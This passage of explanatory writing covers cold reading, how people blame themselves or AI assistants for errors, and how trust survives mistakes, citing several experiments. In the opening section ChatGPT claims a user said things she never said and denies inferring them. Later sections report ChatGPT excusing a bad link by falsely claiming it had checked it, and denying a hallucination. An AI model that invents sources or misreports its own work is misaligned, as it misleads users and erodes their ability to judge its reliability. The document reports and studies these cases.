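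### A ChatGPT user asks for the evidence

One user's conversation with ChatGPT contained both kinds of statement. The user had asked about the affect heuristic, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that people's likes and dislikes shape what they believe. After explaining it, ChatGPT offered to describe how the user's own preferences had formed, based only on what the user had explicitly shared. It mentioned environmental law, Alaska, Switzerland and wellness retreats, among other things. It then offered to apply the analysis to the user's relationships, and described someone who valued evidence and intellectual honesty, preferred depth to superficiality, and disliked performative politics and bad-faith arguments.

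The user found this uncannily accurate and began to wonder whether ChatGPT had access to private messages or a journal. When the user asked for specific examples, ChatGPT replied that the user had expressed frustration with colleagues who were brilliant at strategy but shut down when work became emotional. This was wrong, because the user had no wish for more emotional colleagues. When the user asked for written evidence, ChatGPT denied having inferred anything and claimed that the user had "described that dynamic many times". It also falsely claimed that the user often criticised people who panicked about agency decisions before understanding the law. The user's conversations with ChatGPT did not discuss colleagues at all. When the user pressed for a single example, ChatGPT finally conceded that the user had never explicitly said these things.

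ChatGPT made two mistakes here. The first was guessing without a source. Its description of the user's values was true, as far as the user could tell, but ChatGPT could not show where it had come from. It may have been little more than the kind of sketch Forer gave his students, since few people would say they enjoy bad-faith arguments. The details about Alaska and Switzerland could have come from the user's other conversations, because the settings that let ChatGPT use past chats and stored memories were on. Those details probably made the rest more convincing. Hyman advised readers that once a client believes the reader knows one thing the reader could not have learned normally, the client will assume the reader knows everything.

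The second mistake was to claim a source that did not exist, which is worse because it gives the user a false reason to believe the statement. She can check a guess about her character against what she knows of herself, but when the assistant says "You have told me this many times," she may doubt her memory instead. Few people can recall everything they have typed to an assistant over several months, and Hyman's tea-leaf client had forgotten within the hour what she had said. A less certain user might have concluded that she had made the statement herself.

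The two mistakes also need different corrections. ChatGPT could have made its true guess honestly by calling it a guess. Calling the claim about colleagues a guess would have removed the invented source, but the claim would still have been false.

This account comes from one person who was curious enough to keep asking. It shows that an assistant can make both mistakes in a single conversation, but not how often either happens or how many users would have stopped at the flattering part. It fits the older research in one respect, since the user readily accepted the general description but rejected the specific claims about colleagues as soon as they appeared.

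### Are chatbots mechanical psychics?

Hyman himself compared computers to fortune tellers in 1977. He called Doctor, a version of the early chatbot ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, "a primitive cold reader". The program picked out keywords, turned the user's statements into questions and used stock phrases when it found no match. Some users refused to believe that a computer was writing the replies.

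Gotlib's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* applies Hyman's rules to chatbots. Gotlib, who once gave tarot readings as a magician, argues that chatbots easily follow most of the rules because they are confident, listen well and flatter their users.

In a more ambitious version of the argument, a chatbot's apparent intelligence is itself the product of cold reading. Enthusiasts are the most likely to start long conversations with a chatbot, much as believers are the most likely to visit a psychic. Warnings that the technology is new and sometimes "hallucinates" give them a ready excuse for its mistakes. The replies sound specific but are only statistically likely responses to what the user typed, and the user reads relevance into them. Developers strengthen the effect by training models on ratings from people who often cannot check the facts and so reward whatever sounds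 right.

The argument explains some of what users do. Expectations clearly affect how people experience a chatbot. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, everyone used the same program, but people who expected it to be caring described a more positive interaction than those who expected it to have bad intentions. Gotlib cites research by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn in which many people who watched a fake psychic demonstration believed it was real even after the researchers told them that the performer was a magician. Gotlib infers that reminding people they are talking to a language model would do little good, which is plausible, although Kuhn's audiences were not using chatbots.

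The argument fails as an account of what chatbots can do. A cold reading succeeds because the client decides whether it fits, but a user can't make a broken program work or a wrong train time right by accepting it. Such answers are also more specific than Forer's sketch, since the 22:14 from a particular station on a particular Sunday is the right answer to very few questions. A model does produce its text from probabilities, but an answer produced that way can be correct or incorrect.

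The comparison with psychics works better for things users cannot easily check, such as readings of their character, advice about their relationships and predictions about their future. An assistant's real abilities could make the effect stronger than it is with a psychic, who has to fake the first impressive success. If Hyman was right that clients generalise from one success, users who rightly trust an assistant after it fixes their spreadsheet may also trust it on these subjects without good reason.

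## How people divide blame between themselves and the system

Hyman's fortune tellers got their clients to take the blame for a miss, but users of AI assistants sometimes blame themselves unprompted. A traveller who misses her train because of an assistant's error may decide that she should have mentioned it was Sunday, or that the assistant is useless. Psychologists call a judgement about who or what caused an outcome an attribution. The traveller's attribution affects whether the error lowers her trust in the assistant.

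### Four excuses and their effect on trust

Beginning in the 1970s, the psychologist Bernard Weiner developed an influential theory of how people explain success and failure. He classified causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it will persist) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it). A student who fails an exam may blame low ability (internal, stable and uncontrollable), lack of effort (internal, unstable and controllable) or bad luck (external, unstable and uncontrollable).

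In Weiner's theory, the stability of a cause mainly affects what people expect next. A student who blames low ability expects to fail again, while one who blames bad luck does not. Locus affects self-esteem, and controllability affects guilt and anger. Other researchers added globality, which is whether a cause affects many situations or only one.

The traveller could excuse the wrong train time in at least four ways:

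| Excuse | Who or what caused the error | Will the cause persist? | Who could change it? | Expected effect on trust in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I prompted it badly" | The user | Not if she words it better | The user | None |
| "It was a one-off" | The assistant | No | Nobody | Little or none |
| "It cannot do that" | The assistant | Yes | The developer | Lower for that task only |
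| "The developer is at fault" | The developer | Until the developer fixes it | The developer | Depends on whether she expects a fix |

The first two excuses leave her trust intact because they give her no reason to expect the same error again. "I prompted it badly" even gives her a reason to try again. But if the real cause is the assistant's lack of a current timetable, better wording won't help, and she may miss another train.

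"It cannot do that" is a more useful explanation when it is true, because the user can stop asking about trains and keep asking about recipes. But she may define the weakness too narrowly. If she concludes that the assistant cannot handle Sunday timetables, she will still trust it about Monday timetables, where its information may be just as old.

Blaming the developer changes who a user is angry with, but it should not make her expect better answers, because a badly trained assistant gives the same answers whoever is at fault.

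These predictions come from a theory about people's own successes and failures, and there is less evidence that they apply to computers. *The Influence of Computer-Related Attributions on System Evaluation in Usability Testing* reports tests in which people's attributions correlated with their ratings of the system. The attributions may have influenced the ratings, but a bad system could also lead people to both blame it and rate it poorly.

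### When people blame the computer

People tend to credit themselves for successes and blame failures on other people or on circumstances, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. A computer seems like an ideal thing to blame because it has no reputation to defend and cannot resent the accusation.

Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass tested this idea in *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998). They had people work with a computer whose messages sounded either dominant or submissive, so that its personality either matched the person's own or didn't. People were more likely to blame the computer for failure and take the credit for success when its personality differed from theirs than when it matched. A computer's wording can therefore affect whom people blame.

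Later studies found no consistent tendency to blame the machine. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* tested current and potential users of Microsoft's interface agents, an earlier kind of software helper. Users' attributions depended on the kind of support the agent provided, and they did not always take credit for successes and blame the agent for failures. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study in which people judged an AI driving assistant more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. Bahrami, one of the researchers, suggested that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it.

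Self-interest does seem to matter when people have done something wrong. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) found that people held AI morally responsible for transgressions they had committed themselves, but not for those committed by others. Someone who has behaved badly has more to gain from blaming the AI than someone who was given a wrong train time.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to share credit for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

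### When people blame the human

Recent experiments suggest that working with an AI can make people accept *more* responsibility. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to imagine a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the scenario did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility on a 100-point scale, imagining themselves as the employee in some versions and judging someone else in others.

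| Experiment | Employee judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that the effect operates alongside the self-serving bias, although they conclude that it is strong enough to override the bias. People judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, by 8.5 points with an AI teammate and 9.8 with a human one. Having an AI teammate raised people's ratings of themselves and of others by about the same amount.

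Perceived autonomy best explained the data. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which left the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect, nor did feeling that AI threatened their worth at work.

If autonomy matters this much, people should blame an AI more when it chooses the harmful action itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI as more blameworthy than the user and more of a cause of the harm. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites a similar result for robots by Furlough and colleagues. Participants blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner when the researchers described it as autonomous,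 but only about as much as the surroundings when they described it as non-autonomous.

An assistant that only answers questions is closer to the non-autonomous robot, so people may blame the person who asked. They would probably put more of the blame on an assistant that buys the wrong ticket on its own initiative.

Making an AI seem human can also shift blame away from its developer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which a researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, age, height and hobbies. Participants who saw the AI's mind as more human-like tended to blame the AI more and the company behind it less.

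Two studies of generative AI at work also found that people accept responsibility. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 466 participants. Employees held mainly themselves accountable after both success and failure, though they assigned some accountability to others. *My Fault, Not the Machine's* (Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray, 2025) reports a survey of 630 users, 66.4% of whom said they were primarily at fault for errors in AI-generated work. Their answers had a fairly weak association with occupation.

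Biswas and his co-authors infer that users are not passive victims of automation bias, because their respondents reported evaluating AI output critically (3.65 on a five-point scale) more than accepting it unchanged (2.54). But the cockpit and chatbot experiments showed that people can be poor judges of how much they check, so someone can sincerely accept responsibility for errors and still miss them.

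### Do users blame their own prompts?

Few studies directly measure how people divide blame between themselves and an AI system. Researchers in the workplace studies asked who was accountable or at fault, which is a broader question than whether a bad prompt caused the error. An employee may feel responsible for a report because her name is on it, even if she thinks her prompt was clear. Mercieca and Castillo (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, note that little research has examined how customers evaluate chatbot failures. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, describe their driving simulation as one of the few attribution studies to put actual users through real tasks.

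The clearest evidence of people blaming prompts comes from observers. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In one, the AI helped someone plan a Hawaiian holiday and recommended a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a rare species of flying dog. Fifteen of the 28 considered this bad behaviour, four considered it good and nine had mixed views, often because the mistakes were funny or the user seemed to have spotted them.

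In every scenario, some interviewees blamed the human user. They thought the user should have understood the AI's limits, stopped the conversation or tried another model. Some blamed the programmers instead. People with little experience of AI blamed humans too, but more experienced users frequently pointed to poor prompting. One said the person "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for".

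Experience may teach people that wording matters, as it often does. It may also give them an explanation that fits almost any failure, because a prompt could always have been more specific. Banks did not test whether better prompts would have prevented the errors, and could not have, because the conversations were invented. The sample was small, and one person analysed the interviews.

Observers' judgements also do not show how people explain their own errors. The interviewees were criticising a stranger's prompt and had not themselves lost money on the hotel in a volcano. *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who seek emotional support from AI, has the same limitation. One participant argued that the user was more responsible for a mistake because nobody had forced them to follow the AI, but most participants took the question of responsibility to be about users in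 general.

### What users say to a chatbot that is wrong

*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) examines what people do when an error affects them in real conversations. Erdal searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. He found 24 in which a user recognised an error and pursued it over several messages, and analysed six in detail.

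When the chatbot made errors, users mainly contradicted it with what they knew, tested it with questions whose answers they already had, suggested why it had gone wrong, or complained to it directly. The thesis takes its title from a user who repeatedly asked for a link to a laptop's support page and kept getting bad ones. The user called ChatGPT both "a robot" and "mister", as if it were both a faulty tool and someone who owed an explanation.

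ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, but as Erdal points out, it had never checked. The excuse blamed the link rather than the user or the chatbot. Such replies can affect trust as well as blame. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites research in which robots that accepted responsibility kept people's trust better than robots that blamed something else.

Another user behaved at first as though ChatGPT had misread the request. The user asked for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a patient's right to stop treatment. ChatGPT instead described a woman sterilised without her consent. The user sent the name of the case again and got the same story. Twenty-nine seconds later, the user started a new conversation and added that this was a Canadian court case. This time ChatGPT described a 17-year-old whose parents had refused blood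 transfusions for her. The user told ChatGPT that the answer was incorrect only after this third attempt.

People who repeat or reword a request may be blaming themselves, but they may also just be trying a sensible fix. They do much the same with robots. Erdal cites a study by Stommel and colleagues in which elderly people answered a robot's spoken health survey. They repeated themselves 239 times and rephrased their answers 51 times, mostly because the robot had misheard them or failed to respond. One person said "ten", which the robot heard as "naught", and eventually settled for "nine".

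A third user blamed the system for the error but continued to rely on it. ChatGPT had given the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix, and the user asked whether it had hallucinated (made up) the number. ChatGPT denied this. Several exchanges later, the user asked it for another overview of Perdix, this time including the correct number in the question. Similarly, Kim Kardashian, whom Erdal also mentions, said she often consulted ChatGPT while studying law, even though it was always wrong and had made her fail tests.

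These conversations cannot show how common any of this is. Erdal searched for words such as "wrong" and for repeated apologies from ChatGPT, then kept only conversations in which the user pursued the error. The 24 conversations would therefore leave out anyone who silently blamed their own question and closed the window.

### The moral crumple zone

Accepting blame is reasonable only if a person had enough control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame the nearest human for the failure of an automated system that this person barely controlled. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the person protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

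One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but public accounts that focused on pilot error gave less attention to how the automation had left the pilots unprepared.

A traveller with a phone has more control than those pilots did. She can choose what to ask, look up the timetable and ignore the answer. The comparison fits better when an employer requires someone to approve an AI system's output faster than she can check it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes a related problem in peer review, where reviewers who use AI may be responsible for judgements that are not really their own.

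Blame can also shift from people to the system. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that blaming an algorithm can shield the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. They discuss a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny patients care. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the allegations are true, blaming only the algorithm or only the reviewers would excuse the company.

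### Are hallucinations user error?

Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* predicts that as AI becomes familiar, people will increasingly blame made-up answers on users for choosing the wrong model, writing a poor prompt or giving the model an unsuitable task. The author had co-written a paper on invented citations, and a reader objected that it tested only GPT-4o, which the reader considered too weak to use.

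The reader had a point, since a better model may well make fewer errors. But many people use whatever model an app or employer provides and can't easily compare it with others.

Poor prompting is a weaker explanation for an error when the model lacks a fact, because better wording cannot supply a fact it never learned. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays even though Kalai and colleagues had told it to answer only if it knew. Its answers also varied. Because the same question can produce different answers, a user who rewords a question and gets a better answer may overrate her prompt, crediting it for a change that would have happened anyway.

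Software can also change a prompt after the user has written it. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which people tried to reproduce a target image with DALL-E 3, an image generator. When another AI automatically rewrote their prompts, performance fell by 58% compared with DALL-E 3 alone, often because the rewriting added details or changed the meaning. A user who didn't know about the rewriting could easily blame her own description.

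The argument about unsuitable tasks is the most persuasive, because researchers have known for years that language models invent citations. A professional who asks for a list of sources and does not check them is careless. But developers offer assistants for almost any task, and users cannot always tell which tasks the assistants handle badly.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the cause of an error with the duty to check for it. Erdal describes a municipal report in Tromsø, Norway, meant to inform the closure of eight schools. It cited eleven sources that did not exist, and its authors admitted using ChatGPT. They were responsible for publishing the report without checking the sources, but that does not mean they caused ChatGPT to invent them. If they concluded only that they should have written a better prompt, they might trust the next list of sources just as much.

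### Failures that arise between user and model

Users are sometimes right to think that they contributed to an error. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with help from either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they chose. The researchers also tested the models alone on the scenarios.

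| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Fewer than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Fewer than 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who used other sources. The models could identify the conditions on their own, so something usually went wrong in the conversation or in what people did with the answers. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers.

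A participant who blamed her own description would therefore have had a better case when she missed a condition than when she chose the wrong course of action. The models alone failed to identify a relevant condition only 5.1% of the time, compared with more than 65.5% for people using them, so most of the users' failures probably depended on the interaction. But the models alone chose the wrong course of action 43.7% of the time, compared with at least 55.8% for people using them. Many of the users' wrong choices might have happened even if they had described everything perfectly.

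Users are not entirely to blame for giving incomplete information. A patient with a headache may not know that a stiff neck matters, and a good doctor would ask about it.

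## Why trust outlasts mistakes

A user who blames a wrong answer on her own incomplete description has little reason to trust the assistant less. But people also keep trusting machines after mistakes that were plainly the machine's, and they sometimes abandon machines that make fewer mistakes than people do. Two well-known experiments seem to conflict. In one, people followed a robot during a fire alarm minutes after it had led them into the wrong room. In the other, people turned away from a forecasting model after seeing its errors, although it was more accurate than they were.

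### A forecasting model and a rescue robot

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted the class percentile at which real business students had performed. The model made the same predictions from the same data. One randomly chosen group saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. The bonus paid $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

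People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened in three more studies. In one, about airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another, the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, but they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

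Seeing the errors made people's opinion of the model more accurate. In the first study, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would land within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. But the second group also overestimated themselves, guessing that their own predictions would be that close 33% of the time when the true figure was about 14%. Across the studies, most people who had seen the model perform still bet on the human. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw both sets of results rated the model slightly higher than themselves (37% to 32%).

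*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated emergency. The robot, labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. Once the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just seen it perform badly.

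Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports a total of 42 volunteers, including those who saw other kinds of failure. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

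The volunteers may have had sensible reasons to follow the robot. The route they knew was full of smoke, and a robot that struggles to find a conference room may still have a correct map of the exits. Some may also have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment. The researchers suggested that volunteers under time pressure saw the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

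### Four experiments with right and wrong assistants

Neither study involved a conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the way people use assistants. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

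The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, which the researchers call ground-truth feedback, while others never learned it.

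| Experiment | Feedback? | Average confidence in original answer to final question | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | By one that had been right half the time | By one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
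| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Experiment 3 is the most informative because it randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the final question, the researchers chose the one each student had most confidently answered correctly, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 21% of students, and one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This shows that students without feedback had not learned to distrust the bad assistant, but not that they found it more persuasive.

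Feedback protected students from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to the good one's mistakes. Students who had seen the good assistant proved right four times were the most likely to accept its fifth answer, which was wrong. They could use the feedback to judge which assistant to trust, but not to check whether the fifth answer was right. A user whose assistant has given her correct train times all year is in a similar position on the night it gives her a wrong one.

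In Experiment 1, the assistant had been wrong all four times, and participants knew it. By the fourth conversation, it was persuading only 35% of those it disagreed with. The researchers then asked a question that participants felt unsure about, and the assistant persuaded 61%. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they had been close to guessing. The assistant's final answer was also correct for about half the participants, so the 61% is not an overreliance rate. People often ask an assistant because they have no firm answer of their own, and the result does suggest that a bad record counts for less in those cases.

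These participants' low opinion of the assistant did not stop them. On a seven-point scale, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5. They also could not tell why it had been wrong. They considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them.

People who received no feedback sometimes resisted a false answer but became no warier of the assistant. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded 81% of the no-feedback students it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But on the final question, those who had faced four false arguments were no more resistant than those who had heard four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the assistant was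 unreliable. Similarly, a traveller can ignore an odd suggestion without counting it as a mistake.

The assistant's record mattered even when students had no conversation with it. Half the students in Experiment 3 received only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. Hints persuaded far fewer students than conversations did (17% against 42% overall), but feedback seemed to have much the same effect on both. With feedback, hints from an assistant that had always been right persuaded 25% of students, against 6% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

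Experiment 4 compared the assistant with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. A perfect record made the assistant much more persuasive, as the table shows, but barely helped the humans, who persuaded 51% of people if they had always been right and 45% if they had been right half the time. This partly agrees with Dietvorst's finding that people draw stronger conclusions from a machine's errors than from a person's. But an assistant that had been right half the time still persuaded 55%, at least as many as the humans did. It had started higher, persuading 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before anyone had a record, compared with 50% for the humans. Trust in assistants seems to start high and fall when people learn of errors, and the people in Experiments 2 and 3 who received no feedback had nothing to lower it.

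The human advisers may have gained less from being right because they often explained correct answers badly. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the assistant. The experiments were also brief and offered no reward for accuracy. An assistant that errs by accident may be more or less convincing than one researchers told to argue.

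### How far trust should fall

One mistake should not destroy a user's trust in an assistant that is usually right, so some persistence is reasonable. To judge how much, researchers need a standard for how far a given record of successes and failures ought to move a person's opinion. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use one called the Beta–Bernoulli model:

expected accuracy = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

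Here *p* is the accuracy the person expected at the start, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct answers and failures she has seen since. *S* measures how firmly she held her original opinion, in units of answers. If *p* is 0.8 and *S* is 10, she behaves as if she had already seen ten answers, eight of them right, and adds new answers to that count. "Bernoulli" describes outcomes with only two possibilities, such as right and wrong, and "Beta" is the probability distribution that describes her uncertainty about the assistant's accuracy.

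Suppose the traveller starts with these values and then sees three wrong answers in a row. She should now expect the assistant to be right 8/13 of the time, or 0.62. But if she finds an excuse for each error, such as a recent timetable change or her own vague question, she might count it as only a fifth of an error. Her three errors then add 0.6 to the bottom of the fraction, and her estimate is 8/10.6, or 0.75. The one-fifth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much people discount an error they have excused.

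Someone who makes no excuses for the errors can reach exactly the same estimate. If the traveller had held her original opinion five times as firmly, with *S* at 50, three fully counted errors would leave her at 40/53, also 0.75. A researcher who saw only her final estimate could not tell whether she had explained the errors away or had good reason to be confident beforehand.

The two cases lead to different estimates as she gains experience. Suppose the assistant is right only half the time. If she counts every error in full, her estimate will eventually approach 0.5, though a strong prior opinion will delay this. If she counts successes in full and errors at a fifth, her estimate will approach 0.83, because five errors weigh only as much as one success. She would end up trusting the assistant slightly more than she did at the start. Excusing errors this way can permanently prevent her from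 learning how reliable the assistant is.

### Belief reports that do not move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, compared people with this standard. With help from a simulated AI, 240 people each worked through ten grammar problems, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about images. For each problem, they chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and reported how accurate they expected the AI to be, from 0 to 100.

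People's reports moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribed. Their opinions also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three to four points higher. A user who comes to trust an assistant because it corrects her grammar well may therefore also trust it more to plan her trip.

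The researchers reanalyzed all 7,200 reports separately and found that 67.3% were unchanged from the previous one. The average had combined many unchanged reports with fewer that changed a lot. Across all the reports the researchers could compare with the formula, people adjusted by 0.49 points for every point it prescribed. Among reports that changed, the figure was 0.95. Because this second figure excludes unchanged reports, it does not show that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention.

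People may also have learned something even when their reported estimates stay flat. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, get tired of moving a slider, or change their minds by too little to bother reporting. Under the formula, with *p* at 0.8 and *S* at 10, one correct answer should raise an estimate from 80 to just under 82, and many people would leave the slider alone. One wrong answer should lower it to about 73, which is harder to ignore.

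Other results make it unlikely that rounding explains everything. People who never changed their reports over 30 problems saw feedback just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates were off by about 30 points at both the start and the end, while the others' error fell from 31 points to 21.

The results show little sign that people excused the AI's errors in particular. For equally surprising outcomes, people were slightly more likely to change their reported estimates after an error than after a success. They may have taken errors more seriously, though high estimates also have less room to rise. The task gave people few ways to excuse an error, since the researchers had written the AI's answers in advance and told participants plainly whether each was right.

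### What people will pay for an unreliable tool

People lose nothing by leaving a slider in place, so it helps to look at what they do with money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price each time, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

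Average bids to use the tool fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so errors reduced reliance only slightly. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates people had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively. Bids fell by only six cents between the best and worst records, although the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents.

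By that measure, people came close to the right price for the worst tool and undervalued the best one. They had to write their own prompts in the second stage and may have doubted that they could. A weak response to ten examples can also be sensible. In the Beta–Bernoulli model, a six-cent drop is roughly what one would expect if people's earlier opinions of AI carried as much weight as about 23 answers. Most of them had presumably used AI before.

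Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage than failures on complicated ones, because failing at simple tasks makes a tool seem less predictable. The average bids were $0.23 for simple diagrams and $0.25 for complicated ones, which was not a significant difference. People may care more about how often a tool fails than about whether its failures would seem foolish if a person made them, at least when the interface shows the failure rate, as this one did.

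### Doctors who saw the evidence

In the experiments so far, feedback identified each mistake, but people often see only an outcome and have to work out whether the AI was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested 223 physicians in this situation. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

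The AI's labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each labeled group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

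| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

At the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the classification's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". They had given no earlier rating, and the physicians in the second experiment were not asked for one, so the study cannot show how much trust remained after physicians saw the evidence. Those who rated the classification as more reliable did not show a stronger tendency to treat according to the label.

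The physicians made the label look true by acting on it. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, against 48% of the others, only because more of them got a drug that worked. The AI would have seemed right to a physician who compared the two groups without allowing for treatment. In the second experiment, overall recovery did not depend on treatment, but a physician would still have remembered about 16 "highly sensitive" patients who took the drug and recovered, compared with about eight of the others. To discover the error, a physician needed to leave more of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated and see how many recovered.

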